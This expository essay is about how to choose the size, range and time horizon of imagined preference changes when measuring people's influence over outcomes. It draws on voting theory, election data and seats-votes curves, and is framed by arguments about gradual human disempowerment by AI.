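# Choosing the size, range and time horizon of preference changes when measuring human influence

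## Measuring influence by asking what would happen if people wanted something else

People have influence over an outcome to the extent that the outcome would differ if their preferences differed. Suppose a city council builds a park that most residents wanted. Their preference may not have affected the decision, since the council might have settled on a park years earlier. To learn whether the residents had any influence, we have to ask what the council would have built if most of them had wanted a swimming pool. Such an imagined change in what people want is called a counterfactual preference change.

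The idea comes from an older debate about power. *Measuring Political Inequality* (Bartels, 2023) traces it to mid-century social scientists such as Robert Dahl and Herbert Simon, and to a 1975 book in which Nagel described power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences and outcomes. The philosopher Brian Barry wrote of an "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" (quoted in *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund, 2005).

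### Why anyone wants to measure it

Much of the recent interest comes from an argument about artificial intelligence in a position paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They give two reasons why the economy, culture and the nation-state serve human wants. People control these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers cannot ignore them for long, and a firm that needs workers has to offer them something.

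If AI replaces human labour and thinking, people lose some of the influence they have because institutions need their work and judgement, even if nobody decides to take it away. Voting and consumer choice weaken too. Where a system already serves people badly, AI may make this worse by running it more effectively. Losses in one area also spread to others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence without a sudden AI takeover.

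People have disputed this forecast. Raymond Douglas, one of the co-authors, collected the main objections in *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* (2025). Some critics expect that humanity will have every incentive to fix the problem, or that the technology will favour citizens over governments. Others think the answer is mostly more democracy. Another objection is that total prosperity will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. That may well be right about how much people will have, but it doesn't settle whether they could get something else if they wanted it.

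The argument also assumes that today's systems are aligned with people well enough for errors to get corrected. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the objection that a wrong estimate of this alignment would cast doubt on every conclusion that depends on it. Both sides therefore need a way to measure this alignment, but Moon and Boudreaux (2026) report in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.

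In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why the erosion of human control is easy to miss. Each decision to delegate something to AI can make perfect sense, while millions of them add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. Boudreaux would track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a single system handles. These trends are useful but ambiguous. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a world where everyone uses AI to write all their code. People there may have lost control of their software or gained far more control over it, and the adoption rate would be the same in both cases. Asking whether the software would change if its users wanted different software at least tries to distinguish the two.

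The same post gives an example of how a measure of power can go wrong. An AI hands you a remote control to the universe but does not tell you what the buttons do. A measure that counts the outcomes you could bring about would rate you as nearly omnipotent. But if your wishes changed tomorrow, the universe would not change to match them, because you would still be pressing buttons at random. A measure based on preferences would correctly rate your power as low.

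### Responsiveness and congruence

Suppose a king who consults nobody likes cheap wine and keeps it cheap. His subjects like cheap wine too, so they have what they want. If they turned against drink and wanted a heavy tax on it, the king would still keep wine cheap, because his own taste would not have changed. The subjects therefore have no influence over the price of wine, even while it suits them.

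Congruence is how closely an outcome matches what people want, whatever the reason for the match. Responsiveness is how much the outcome changes when collective preferences change. The king's policy was perfectly congruent at first but never responsive.

Barry called the subjects' position luck, meaning the probability of getting what you want without trying. On this view, as Lukes and Haglund explain it, if Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful. The political scientist Keith Dowding developed the point into a definition of power that also relies on imagined preferences, but Dowding varies the preferences of everybody *except* the actor, to see how much opposition the actor could overcome. Lukes and Haglund distrust the contrast between luck and power. They argue that a single match between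 wishes and outcomes can be luck, but a match that persists for decades needs an explanation, which is often power. Owners of capital may get favourable policy without doing anything because politicians know that a collapse in investment would hurt the economy and their own chances of re-election. The objection is a good one, and it affects how to run the test. If the king keeps wine cheap because he fears a riot, his policy will change when his subjects' wishes do, even though none of them has ever tried to influence him. Only the counterfactual distinguishes him from a king who keeps wine cheap because he happens to want the same thing as his subjects.

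A more responsive government can also be less congruent with what its citizens want. Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, imagines two governments, each with a minimum wage of 11 dollars. Citizens of the first want 10 dollars and then come to want 11. Their government does nothing, and its wage now matches what they want. Citizens of the second want 8 dollars and then 9. Their government raises the wage to 12, matching the 1-dollar change, but the wage is still 3 dollars above what they want.

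Responsiveness and congruence are also only weakly related in real legislatures. Matsusaka studied 4,192 votes by American state legislators on 33 laws that citizens later challenged in referendums, which recorded each district's opinion of the same law. For each law and chamber, Matsusaka computed congruence, the share of legislators who voted with their district's majority, and responsiveness, usually measured as the slope of a line relating legislators' votes to district support. Across the 66 cases, the slope accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in congruence. The steepest slope was in the North Dakota senate in 2015, where only 35.6% of votes matched the district majority.

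Matsusaka's slope compares districts at a single moment, so it measures whether legislators from keener districts voted yes more often. It doesn't measure what any of them would have done if their own district had changed its mind. Bartels describes how much the two can differ. A foreign threat can make the public want more defence spending and also make officials spend more, so that budgets follow opinion closely even if officials never look at a poll. Policy can also shape opinion. Citizens of countries with large welfare states may favour them because they grew up with them. Below, responsiveness always means the counterfactual effect of a change in opinion, which Bartels calls influence.

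The legislators in the same referendum data are partly like the king. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (2025), Matsusaka found that legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. When their own ideology conflicted with the district's wishes, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. So a good part of the agreement came from legislators who resembled their voters and did as they pleased. Unlike the king, they were elected, so a district whose views changed permanently could replace its legislator. A seat that looks unresponsive this year might therefore look quite responsive over a decade.

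Policy can also respond to opinion without matching what most people want. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated support for 39 policies in each American state and found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but agreed with the majority only half the time. This can happen if states tend to adopt a policy only when support is well above one half. More support then makes adoption more likely, but many majorities still lose.

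Matsusaka thinks congruence is a clearer measure of representation than responsiveness, and asks what responsiveness is supposed to capture. That seems fair if representation means legislators voting as their constituents would. But congruence can exist without influence. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page coined the phrase "democracy by coincidence" for a system in which ordinary citizens get their way only because they happen to agree with the elites who decide. Bartels cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny for the view that democracy requires the people's control over policy, not the satisfaction of their policy preferences. The disempowerment argument is also about control. People could be content with a society run by AI systems for years and discover only when they wanted something else that they had no influence over it.

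### The response curve

Let $P$ be collective preferences and $Y$ the outcome. $P$ might be a full list of what every person wants, or a single number such as the share of voters in favour of a proposal. The response curve shows $Y$ as a function of $P$, with the rest of society held fixed. Congruence depends on how close the outcome at today's preferences, a single point on the curve, is to what people want. Responsiveness depends on the shape of the curve. Under the like-minded king, the curve is flat, and the outcome matches what people want only by coincidence.

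Outcomes take time to follow preferences, so the curve needs a date. Let $Y_h(P)$ be the outcome $h$ years from now if preferences stay at $P$, and $Y_h(P')$ the outcome $h$ years after they move to $P'$. The general measure is

$$\Delta Y = Y_h(P') - Y_h(P).$$

The second term is the outcome that would have occurred without the change in preferences, which need not be the same as today's outcome. If the council had already planned a pool for next year, a surge of enthusiasm for pools should not count as its cause. Nobody can observe both terms, because preferences either change or they don't, so in most real cases we have to estimate one of them from a model or a comparison with another place. When the decision follows a written rule, we can calculate both.

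### A town of 1,001 voters

A town of 1,001 voters is deciding by simple majority whether to close its main street to cars, so the street closes if at least 501 people vote yes. Currently 400 voters, about 40%, support closing it. Set $Y = 1$ if the street closes and $Y = 0$ if it stays open. The response curve is 0 up to 500 yes votes and 1 from 501 onward.

Suppose two people measure how much influence the voters have in the same town, under the same rule. The first imagines support rising by 5 percentage points, perhaps because opinion there seldom moves by more than that. The count goes from 400 to about 450, the street stays open, and $\Delta Y = 0$, so the first person concludes that the decision does not respond to what people want. The second wants to know what a large change in opinion would do, and imagines a rise of 15 points. The count reaches about 550, the street closes, and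 $\Delta Y = 1$, the largest value possible, so the second person concludes that the voters control the outcome completely. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and their conclusions differ only because they imagined changes of different sizes.

The 5-point test also can't distinguish majority rule from rule by one person who happens to agree with the majority. Suppose a second town is identical except that a mayor decides alone and dislikes the idea of closing the street, so it stays open, as 60% of residents want. A 5-point rise in support for closing it gives $\Delta Y = 0$ in both towns. A 15-point rise brings support to 55%, which closes the street in the first town but not in the second.

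Moon and Boudreaux's approach would also distinguish the two towns, without imagining any particular shift in opinion. Their metrics describe decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. They cover how these coalitions are distributed, how large the smallest ones are, and whether the members of the smallest ones are humans or AI systems. In the first town any 501 voters form a decisive coalition, while in the second the mayor alone is enough. Neither fact depends on current support. Moon and Boudreaux think the metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes, but they are easiest to compute where a rule sets who can decide, and no such rule exists for a culture or for most of an economy.

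The formula requires the measurer to choose a range, the set of alternative preferences to consider, as well as the size of the imagined change. Both measurers looked only at rising support, and a 15-point fall would have left the street open just as a 5-point rise did. If the range includes more than one alternative, the measurer also has to weight each one by its probability. With equal weights on the 5-point and 15-point rises, the average change in the outcome is 0.5. If the larger rise has only one chance in ten, the average is 0.1.

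Measured influence also depends on whether people change together or separately. If one voter switches alone, the count rises to 401 and the street stays open, but if 101 switch together, the street closes. The time horizon $h$ matters whenever there is a delay between a shift in opinion and the next vote.

The last choice concerns feedback, or preference endogeneity, where the outcomes people are supposed to influence partly shape their preferences. Suppose the street closes, and five years later 70% of voters want to keep it closed. Some wanted it closed all along, and others changed their minds because they got used to the quiet. Someone who enters the 70% as $P$ and treats it as the cause of the closure gets part of the causation backwards.

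## How to measure the size of a change in collective preferences

The two people who measured influence in the town imagined changes of 5 and 15 percentage points. Percentage points are a natural unit for a yes-or-no vote, but they measure only how many people end up on each side. Other units measure how many people changed their minds, how far each of them moved, or how strongly they feel, so a change that is large in one unit can be zero in another.

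### Percentage support and switching

A change in support for one option does not measure movement among the others. In the British general election of 2024, Labour's share of the vote rose by 1.6 points, from 32.1% to 33.7%, but its seats rose from 202 to 411. Reform UK's share rose by 12.3 points and it won five seats. *The Most Disproportionate UK Election* (Miori and Green, 2025) attributes much of Labour's gain to two causes. Many Conservative voters moved to Reform, which lowered the share Labour needed to win a constituency, and Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters voted tactically for whichever party seemed better placed locally. Labour also took a handful of Conservative seats where its own share had fallen.

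To include every option, let $s_j$ be the share of people who favour option $j$ before the change and $s'_j$ the share afterwards. The net change is

$$N = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |s'_j - s_j|,$$

where the half prevents double counting, since every point that one option loses goes to another. Gross switching is the share of people who changed their choice. It can never be smaller than the net change and is often much larger, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

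Garland (2024), in *Why are voters switching parties more than ever?*, distinguishes aggregate volatility, the net change in parties' vote shares, from individual volatility, the share of voters who switch parties. Garland reports that aggregate volatility in 2024 was the highest since 1931, though Labour's share barely moved. Many voters can also switch without much change in the totals. According to the British Election Study's *Voter Volatility* (2019), 33% of voters switched party between the 2015 and 2017 elections. One in eight Conservative voters went to Labour and one in eleven Labour voters went the other way, so part of this movement cancelled out. Between 2010 and 2015, the Greens lost 46% of their voters while their share of the vote tripled.

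Two separate polls are enough to estimate the net change, but we have to ask the same people twice to measure gross switching. If an outcome depends only on totals, as in the town's vote, gross switching doesn't affect it beyond the net change. Gross switching is better evidence than net change of how settled people's views are.

### Rankings and swaps

When people rank several options, they can change their minds without changing their first choice. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, measure such changes with the swap distance, also called the Kendall tau distance. It is the number of pairs of options whose order differs between two rankings, or equivalently the fewest swaps of neighbouring options that turn one ranking into the other. With $m$ options, the largest possible distance is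 $m(m-1)/2$. Adding up the distances for all voters gives the distance between two electorates.

Suppose 100 voters choose among plans A, B and C, and the plan with the most first places wins. Of these voters, 45 rank A over B over C, 40 rank B over A over C, and 15 rank C over B over A. Plan A wins with 45 first places. If 3 voters in the group of 45 swap A and B, A has 42 first places and B has 43, so B wins. If all 45 swap B and C instead, the swap distance is fifteen times as large, but A still wins because they all still rank it first.

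| Change in preferences | Voters who change | Net change in first places | Swap distance | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A-supporters swap A and B | 3 | 3 points | 3 | B |
| All 45 A-supporters swap B and C | 45 | 0 | 45 | A |
| All 40 B-supporters swap A and B | 40 | 40 points | 40 | A |
| 3 A-supporters reverse their whole ranking | 3 | 3 points | 9 | A |
| 3 A-supporters and 3 B-supporters swap A and B | 6 | 0 | 6 | A |

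None of the three measures of size predicts the winner. If forty B-supporters move to A, A's lead only grows. If three A-supporters move to B, B wins, but if they instead reverse their rankings and put C first, A still wins with 42 first places to B's 40. Besides the size of the change, the winner depends on where people started, which way they moved and how the voting rule counts their rankings, so anyone who imagines a preference change has to state its direction as well as its size.

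Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins at the start with 140 points to A's 130. If the 45 A-supporters then move B below C, B drops to 95 points and A wins, whereas the same change did not affect the result under the first-places rule.

The effect of a change can also depend on who makes it. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) describes an election in which 3% of Republican voters can change the winner by swapping two candidates in their rankings, but 3% of Democratic voters making the same swap cannot. Rules that use only the head-to-head margins between candidates avoid this.

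A small change in preferences can also have a large effect on the outcome. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) studies elections in which voters choose a committee by marking every candidate they approve of. One extra mark can replace at most one member under simple approval voting, but it can replace the whole committee under several rules that aim for diverse or proportional committees.

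### Opinions that come in degrees

Opinions about cars on the main street might run from 0, for people who strongly want to keep them, to 10, for people who strongly want them gone. The earth mover's distance treats the distribution of opinion as a heap of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape it into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. Moving ten people from 4 to 6 takes 20 units of work, and so does moving two people from 0 to 10. But if everyone at 6 or above votes to remove the cars, the first change adds ten votes and the second adds two.

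In *A new measure of congruence*, Lupu, Selios and Warner (2017) introduced this distance to political science to compare voters' preferences with those of elected elites. They argued that older measures ignored information in the data, required arbitrary decisions about how to group answers, and could handle only one dimension at a time. We can also use it to compare a public with itself at two dates. It detects polarisation that an average would miss: if a hundred people at 5 split evenly between 0 and 10, the average is still 5 but the distance is 500. Like the net change, it leaves out moves that cancel, such as two people trading places. We also have to decide how far apart two opinions are, which is easy on a numbered scale but much harder for, say, religions.

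Researchers often combine answers to many questions into a position on a latent scale, which represents opinion that they can't observe directly. Such a scale has no natural zero or unit. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that one model beats the other. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. The site therefore fixes one reference model at 1,114 points, and multiplies the scores by 400 before displaying them.

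A common solution is to measure shifts in standard deviations, where a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. But its size depends on whether it describes the spread of individual opinions or of group averages. Suppose that 40% of the town wants to close the street, that opinions follow a bell curve, and that people vote yes when their opinion is above a fixed cutoff. If everyone's opinion shifts by one standard deviation of individual opinion, support rises to about 77%. A researcher who compares towns might instead use the standard deviation of the towns' average opinions. If that is a fifth as large, a shift of one standard deviation raises support only to about 48%, and the street stays open. The same distinction matters for studies that report how much policy in American states changes per standard deviation of opinion.

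Strength of feeling is the hardest thing to measure. Miori and Green took voters' ratings of each party from 0 to 10 and treated the highest-rated party as the preferred one, provided it scored at least 5. Someone whose rating of Labour drops from 10 to 6, while every other party stays at 5 or below, has lost a lot of enthusiasm, but their preferred party is the same and a ranking would show no change. The lost enthusiasm may still affect outcomes if the person stops campaigning or stays at home on election day. Ratings capture this loss, but adding them up assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, which is hard to check.

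### Why effects per unit are hard to compare

A natural way to compare studies is to divide the change in the outcome by the size of the change in preferences, but the result depends on the unit used for preferences. In the town, a rise in support from 40% to 55% closes the street, so responsiveness is 1/15, or about 0.067 per percentage point. With the same bell curve as before, that rise is a shift of 0.38 standard deviations of individual opinion, which makes responsiveness about 2.6 per standard deviation. Measured against the spread of town averages, the same rise is a shift of 1.9 standard deviations, and responsiveness is about 0.53 per standard deviation.

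There is no fixed rate for converting between percentage points, standard deviations and swaps. A rise from 40% to 55% takes a shift of 0.38 standard deviations, but a rise from 80% to 95% takes 0.80, because fewer of the remaining opponents are close to the cutoff. Percentages can't be converted into swaps without people's full rankings. Swap counts are also not comparable between rankings of different lengths. Three swaps can reverse a ranking of three options, but they change the order of only three of the 45 pairs in a ranking of ten. Boehmer and colleagues therefore rescale their measure of random change by the number of candidates.

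The claim that one government is twice as responsive as another is meaningful only if the studies of the two governments used the same unit and imagined similar changes from similar starting points. Otherwise the ratio may reflect the choice of units. If a study publishes the outcomes before and after each imagined change, along with the distribution of opinion, others can at least redo the calculation in a common unit.

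### The smallest change that changes the result

Another approach starts from the result and works backwards. The margin of victory is the smallest number of voters who would have to change their preferences for the result to change. Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026), in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, define it for a rule $r$ and a list of rankings $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{MoV}(\pi, r) = \min\{k : r(\pi') \neq r(\pi) \text{ for some } \pi' \text{ that differs from } \pi \text{ in at most } k \text{ rankings}\}.$$

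In the election with 100 voters, at least 3 people would have to change their preferences to change the outcome. In the town, at least 101 would have to, because support has to rise from 400 to 501. In the town where the mayor decides alone, no number of residents is enough.

Under voting rules that work in rounds, the margin can be much smaller than the one calculated from the final round. In instant-runoff voting, officials repeatedly eliminate the last-placed candidate and pass those ballots to each voter's next choice. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) gives an example in which candidate X has 55 first places, Y has 41 and Z has 40. Z is eliminated, 25 of Z's voters have X next and the rest named nobody else, so X beats Y by 80 to 41. A single voter moving from Y to Z would make X lose, although 20 voters would have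 to switch from X to Y to reverse the final round. With that one change, Y is eliminated instead, all of Y's remaining voters have Z next, and Z beats X by 81 to 55. In the seat of Lismore in the 2015 New South Wales election, the margin calculated from the final round was 1,173 votes, but the true margin was 209.

Computing the margin is easy for plurality, where the candidate with the most first places wins. For rules with successive eliminations the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every large election, though real elections are often manageable. *Advances in STV Margin Computation* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2026) studies the single transferable vote, a related system that fills several seats at once. In Glasgow's 2007 council elections, margins ranged from 3 ballots in Pollokshields to 528 of 5,410 in Springburn. For larger contests, researchers may only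 be able to find a range. *STV Audit Graphs* (Heitzmann, 2026) puts the margin in an Australian Senate race in Victoria, with 4.1 million ballots, between 11,500 and about 16,000. Heitzmann also notes that under this system a ballot in support of a candidate can sometimes harm that candidate, so a shift in preferences towards a candidate may not help them. Such paradoxes turn up in fewer than 6% of recorded elections.

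The margin also depends on which new result we consider. About 4.56 million people voted in New South Wales. Blom, Stuckey and Teague calculated that 10,398 changed votes would have cost the governing coalition its majority. A government of Labor and the Greens would have required 16,349 changed votes, and a Labor government without the Greens would have required 22,746.

One weakness of the margin of victory as a measure of size is that it counts voters without considering how far each one has to move. Boehmer and colleagues compare two plurality elections that A wins by 50 votes to 49, so the margin of victory is 1 in both. In the first, all of A's voters rank B second, so B wins if one of them swaps their top two candidates. In the second, A's voters all rank B last, so one of them has to move B from the bottom of their ranking to the top.

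It also describes the most effective change rather than a likely one. Huang and colleagues found a similar worst case on Chatbot Arena, where removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model. That requires removing exactly the right two votes, and removing a random pair would almost certainly leave the top-ranked model unchanged.

### Random swaps in real elections

To study more ordinary changes, Boehmer and colleagues replaced every ranking $v$ in an election with a random ranking $v'$, with rankings closer to the original being more likely. In their model the probability of $v'$ is proportional to $\phi^{\kappa(v,v')}$, where $\kappa$ is the swap distance and $\phi$ sets the amount of noise. They rescaled the noise to run from 0, where nothing changes, to 1, where every ranking is equally likely. They then simulated many noisy elections to find the lowest noise level at which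 the original winner wins less than half the time. They call this level the 50%-winner threshold, and a low threshold means that the winner is fragile.

The team treated each Formula 1 season as an election in which every race ranks the drivers. Across 38 seasons, the average threshold was 0.36. Some winners were very fragile. In 2007, the champion lost the title 22% of the time after an average of five random swaps across the whole season.

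The winners of political elections were usually much safer. In the 2014 council elections in 1,317 Polish towns and cities, where the winner was the party with the most seats, the average threshold was 0.78 among elections without a tie, and only 98 elections had thresholds below 0.5. Of twelve British general elections from 1974 to 2019, only the two in 1974 had thresholds below 0.9. In February 1974, Labour won 301 seats to the Conservatives' 297, and the threshold was 0.07, or about 89 swaps. With about 13 swaps, Labour lost its lead 12% of the time.

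The gap between first and second place was only a rough guide to fragility, with a correlation of 0.66 in Formula 1 and 0.48 in Poland. Each "voter" in the political data is a constituency that ranks the parties by their local results, so one swap can require thousands of people to change their minds. Random swaps also push in every direction and largely cancel out. A winner with a high threshold would therefore survive scattered errors and changes of mind, but voters acting together might still be able to remove them.

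The voting rule also affects how robust the winner is. In simulated elections, plurality produced the most fragile winners of five rules, while the Borda count was among the most robust. An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020), also found that Borda winners usually survive random swaps better than plurality winners.

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects a city should fund. In *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) added noise to 460 real elections by redrawing each approval with some probability, up to 25%. When the most popular affordable projects were funded in order, the noise usually changed the set of funded projects in 77 of the 460 elections. Under a rule that gives each voter an equal share of the budget to spend, it usually did so in 187. These figures count any change, but on average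 more than 95% of the funded projects kept their funding. Measuring the size of the consequence therefore also requires choosing a unit, such as the share of funded projects that changed.

In one Warsaw district, randomly flipping 0.24% of approvals usually changed the result. An expensive project with 268 approvals had lost to a cheaper one with 269. When the flips pushed the expensive project ahead, it used so much of the budget that another project, with 209 approvals, almost always lost its funding, even if nobody had changed their mind about it.

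## Why small changes show nothing under majority rule and other thresholds

In the Warsaw district, flipping 0.24% of approvals usually changed the result. The same proportion of the town's voters is two or three people, too few to close the main street. Considering only changes this small shows that the outcome stays the same, but not whether support was 2 votes short of the threshold or 200.

### The slope of a step

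Local sensitivity is the slope of the response curve at today's preferences:

$$Y'(P) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\frac{Y(P+\varepsilon)-Y(P)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The slope is an attractive measure because a smooth curve looks almost straight close up. Once we know the slope, we can multiply it by the size of any small change to predict the effect, without guessing how society would behave if people wanted something very different.

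Under majority rule, the outcome $Y$ jumps instead of changing smoothly with support. Let $P$ be the share of yes votes, and for simplicity let it take any value between 0 and 1. Then $Y = 1$ if $P$ is above one half, and $Y = 0$ otherwise. At 40% support, any $\varepsilon$ smaller than 10 points leaves $Y$ at 0, so the slope is 0. At 60%, small changes leave $Y$ at 1, so the slope is also 0. At exactly 50%, a tiny fall changes nothing, but a tiny rise changes $Y$ from 0 to 1. The change in $Y$ divided by $\varepsilon$ is then $1/\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the slope is undefined.

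Under majority rule, local sensitivity is therefore zero at every level of support except the threshold, where it is undefined. At 40% support, local sensitivity can't distinguish majority rule from the mayor any better than the 5-point test could.

### The chance of being decisive

We can get a smooth curve by treating the votes as uncertain. Suppose each of the 1,001 voters says yes with probability $p$, independently of the others, and let $f(p)$ be the probability that the proposal passes. The slope of $f$ is the sum of the voters' chances of being decisive, a result called the Russo–Margulis formula.

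*The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) proves it by giving each voter a separate probability. Let voter $i$ say yes with probability $p_i$. If $A_i$ is the chance that the proposal passes when $i$ votes yes, and $B_i$ is the chance that it passes when $i$ votes no, then the overall chance of passing is

$$p_i A_i + (1-p_i)B_i.$$

Since people vote independently, $A_i$ and $B_i$ don't depend on $p_i$, and the slope with respect to $p_i$ is $A_i - B_i$. An extra yes vote can never defeat the proposal, so this difference is the probability that the other votes fall in such a way that $i$'s vote settles the result. In that case voter $i$ is decisive. Raising $p$ raises every $p_i$ at once, and the effects add up:

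$$f'(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(\text{voter } i \text{ is decisive}).$$

In the town, a voter is decisive only if the other 1,000 split 500 to 500. All 1,001 voters have the same chance of this, so

$$f'(p) = 1001\binom{1000}{500}p^{500}(1-p)^{500}.$$

| Probability of a yes, $p$ | Chance that the proposal passes | Chance that a given voter is decisive | Slope $f'(p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 in 12 billion | 1 in 29 billion | 0.000000035 |
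| 0.45 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.17 |
| 0.48 | 10% | 1 in 88 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 1 in 40 | 25 |

The slope at 40% is no longer exactly zero, but it is negligible. Raising $p$ from 0.40 to 0.45 increases the chance of closing the street by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while raising it to 0.55 makes closure more than 99.9% likely. The two people who imagined rises of 5 and 15 points would still disagree almost completely.

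Comparing rules by their slopes can also give perverse results. Suppose the town lets its librarian decide alone, and the librarian, like everyone else, says yes with probability $p$. The chance of closure is then $p$, so the slope is 1 everywhere. At $p = 0.4$ this is about 29 million times the slope under majority rule. By this measure, taking the vote away from the other 1,000 people would make the town far more responsive.

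At $p = 0.5$ the ranking reverses, and majority rule has 25 times the librarian's slope. The exercises in *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) include proving that no other rule has a steeper slope there, as long as an extra yes can never turn a pass into a failure. But under both rules, $f$ rises from 0 when everyone is certain to say no to 1 when everyone is certain to say yes, so its average slope over the whole range is 1. Under majority rule, $f$ is steep near one half and flat elsewhere. The next section covers measures that use the whole range.

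### Sharper thresholds in larger electorates

More voters make the problem worse. With 1,001 voters, the chance of passing climbs from 1% to 99% as $p$ goes from about 46.3% to 53.7%. With 1,000,001 voters, the same climb happens between 49.88% and 50.12%. The slope at $p = 0.5$ rises to about 800, while the slope at $p = 0.4$ has more than 8,800 zeros after the decimal point. The range of $p$ over which the climb happens narrows in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters, because random differences between voters cancel out more completely in a larger group.

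Mathematicians call this a sharp threshold. Friedgut and Kalai proved that one appears under any rule that treats all voters alike and in which extra support never hurts. *Optimal Thresholds for Monotone Non-Boolean Functions* (2025) restates and extends their result. *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (2010) proves a version of the Russo–Margulis formula for choices among more than two options. Roughly speaking, according to *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019), a sharp threshold appears unless the result depends heavily on very few inputs. A rule that spreads power evenly over many people therefore tends to look unresponsive to small changes, while the librarian's curve stays equally steep however large the town grows.

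These calculations assume that people vote independently. If their opinions are correlated, the chance that one person's vote is decisive can be very different, as a later section explains.

### Many thresholds can add up to a slope

A society rarely settles everything with a single vote, and small changes may show an effect when there are many votes. Suppose 100 towns each vote on closing their own main street, with support spread evenly from 30% in the least supportive town to 70% in the most supportive. If support rises by 1 point everywhere, two or three more towns close their streets. If it rises by 15 points, 37 or 38 more do. Both changes give about 2.5 more closures per point, so the size of the imagined change hardly matters.

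Let $G(x)$ be the share of towns where support is at most $x$. If support rises by $\delta$ everywhere, the share of towns that close their streets is $1 - G(\tfrac{1}{2}-\delta)$. The slope of this share with respect to $\delta$ is the density of towns just below the threshold, so a region responds to small changes when support in many of its towns is just below one half.

This reply works only if the thresholds are spread out around today's preferences. If 60 of the towns have 40% support and the other 40 have 65%, nothing changes until support has risen by 10 points, and then 60 towns close their streets at once. We have to check how support varies across the towns before relying on the average.

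### Votes and seats

Legislatures are the best-studied example, because each district elects a member by a threshold rule and the districts differ in how they vote. The seats–votes curve shows a party's share of seats, $S$, as a function of its share of the vote, $V$. Katz, King and Rosenblatt (2018), in *Theoretical Foundations and Empirical Evaluations of Partisan Fairness in District-Based Democracies*, define responsiveness as its slope, $\partial S/\partial V$. Because seats come in whole numbers, in practice researchers use the change between two vote shares:

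$$\rho(V,V') = \frac{S(V')-S(V)}{V'-V}.$$

Researchers may measure how seats respond to votes between two points close to the actual result or across a wider band, such as 45% to 55% of the vote. In *Enhancing Democracy Through Legislative Redistricting*, Gelman and King (1994) went 1 percentage point either side of the actual result in 267 American state elections and found an average of about 2, meaning that an extra 1% of the vote brought an extra 2% of the seats. Using the 45% to 55% band, Katz and colleagues found values between 1 and 3 for most of 963 state legislatures.

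Each election gives only one point on the curve, so researchers have to estimate the others. The usual method, uniform swing, adds the same number of points to a party's vote in every district and counts the seats again. In a five-district map from *Bounds and Bugs* (2024), a party gets 20%, 30%, 55%, 60% and 65% of the vote, so it averages 46% and wins three seats. It would gain a fourth only with a swing of more than 20 points in its favor, and lose one only with a swing of more than 5 points against it. Responsiveness is therefore zero at the actual vote and over the 45–55% band. As the party's vote rises from 30% to 80%, however, it goes from no seats to all five, an average responsiveness of 2.

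In 2018 Missouri voters added a uniform-swing test to their state constitution. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (2020) describes the test as shifting the vote by each whole number of points from −5 to +5 to see how a districting plan responds. On the five-district map, ten of the eleven shifts would leave the party with three seats, and the shift of −5 would produce an exact tie in one district.

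*Bounds and Bugs* warns that uniform swing is not likely to happen in practice. Katz and colleagues tested how much this matters by using one election to predict the seats in the next, given the actual change in the overall vote. Across 646 pairs of state elections, the median error was zero, and the middle half of the errors ran from −2.5 to +2.1 percentage points of seats. The errors didn't grow with the size of the swing. This is good evidence for the method, but it is less reassuring for small changes. If 1 point of votes usually moves about 2 points of seats, an error of 2 points is as large as the effect of a 1-point swing. For a 10-point swing, the same error would be a small part of the effect.

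A more realistic version adds random variation to each district, so a party that is slightly ahead will probably win but may not. *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2022) used this approach on the district map for the 2022 US House elections. Between 45% and 55% of the national vote, each extra point brought a party 7.8 of the 435 seats on average. We can calculate the slope near the baseline from the paper's other figures. Thirty-four districts had a baseline vote within 2.5 points of an even split, so under uniform swing a 5-point range around the baseline would change 34 seats, or 6.8 per point. In Gelman and King's units, responsiveness is about 1.6 near the baseline and 1.8 over the 45–55% band.

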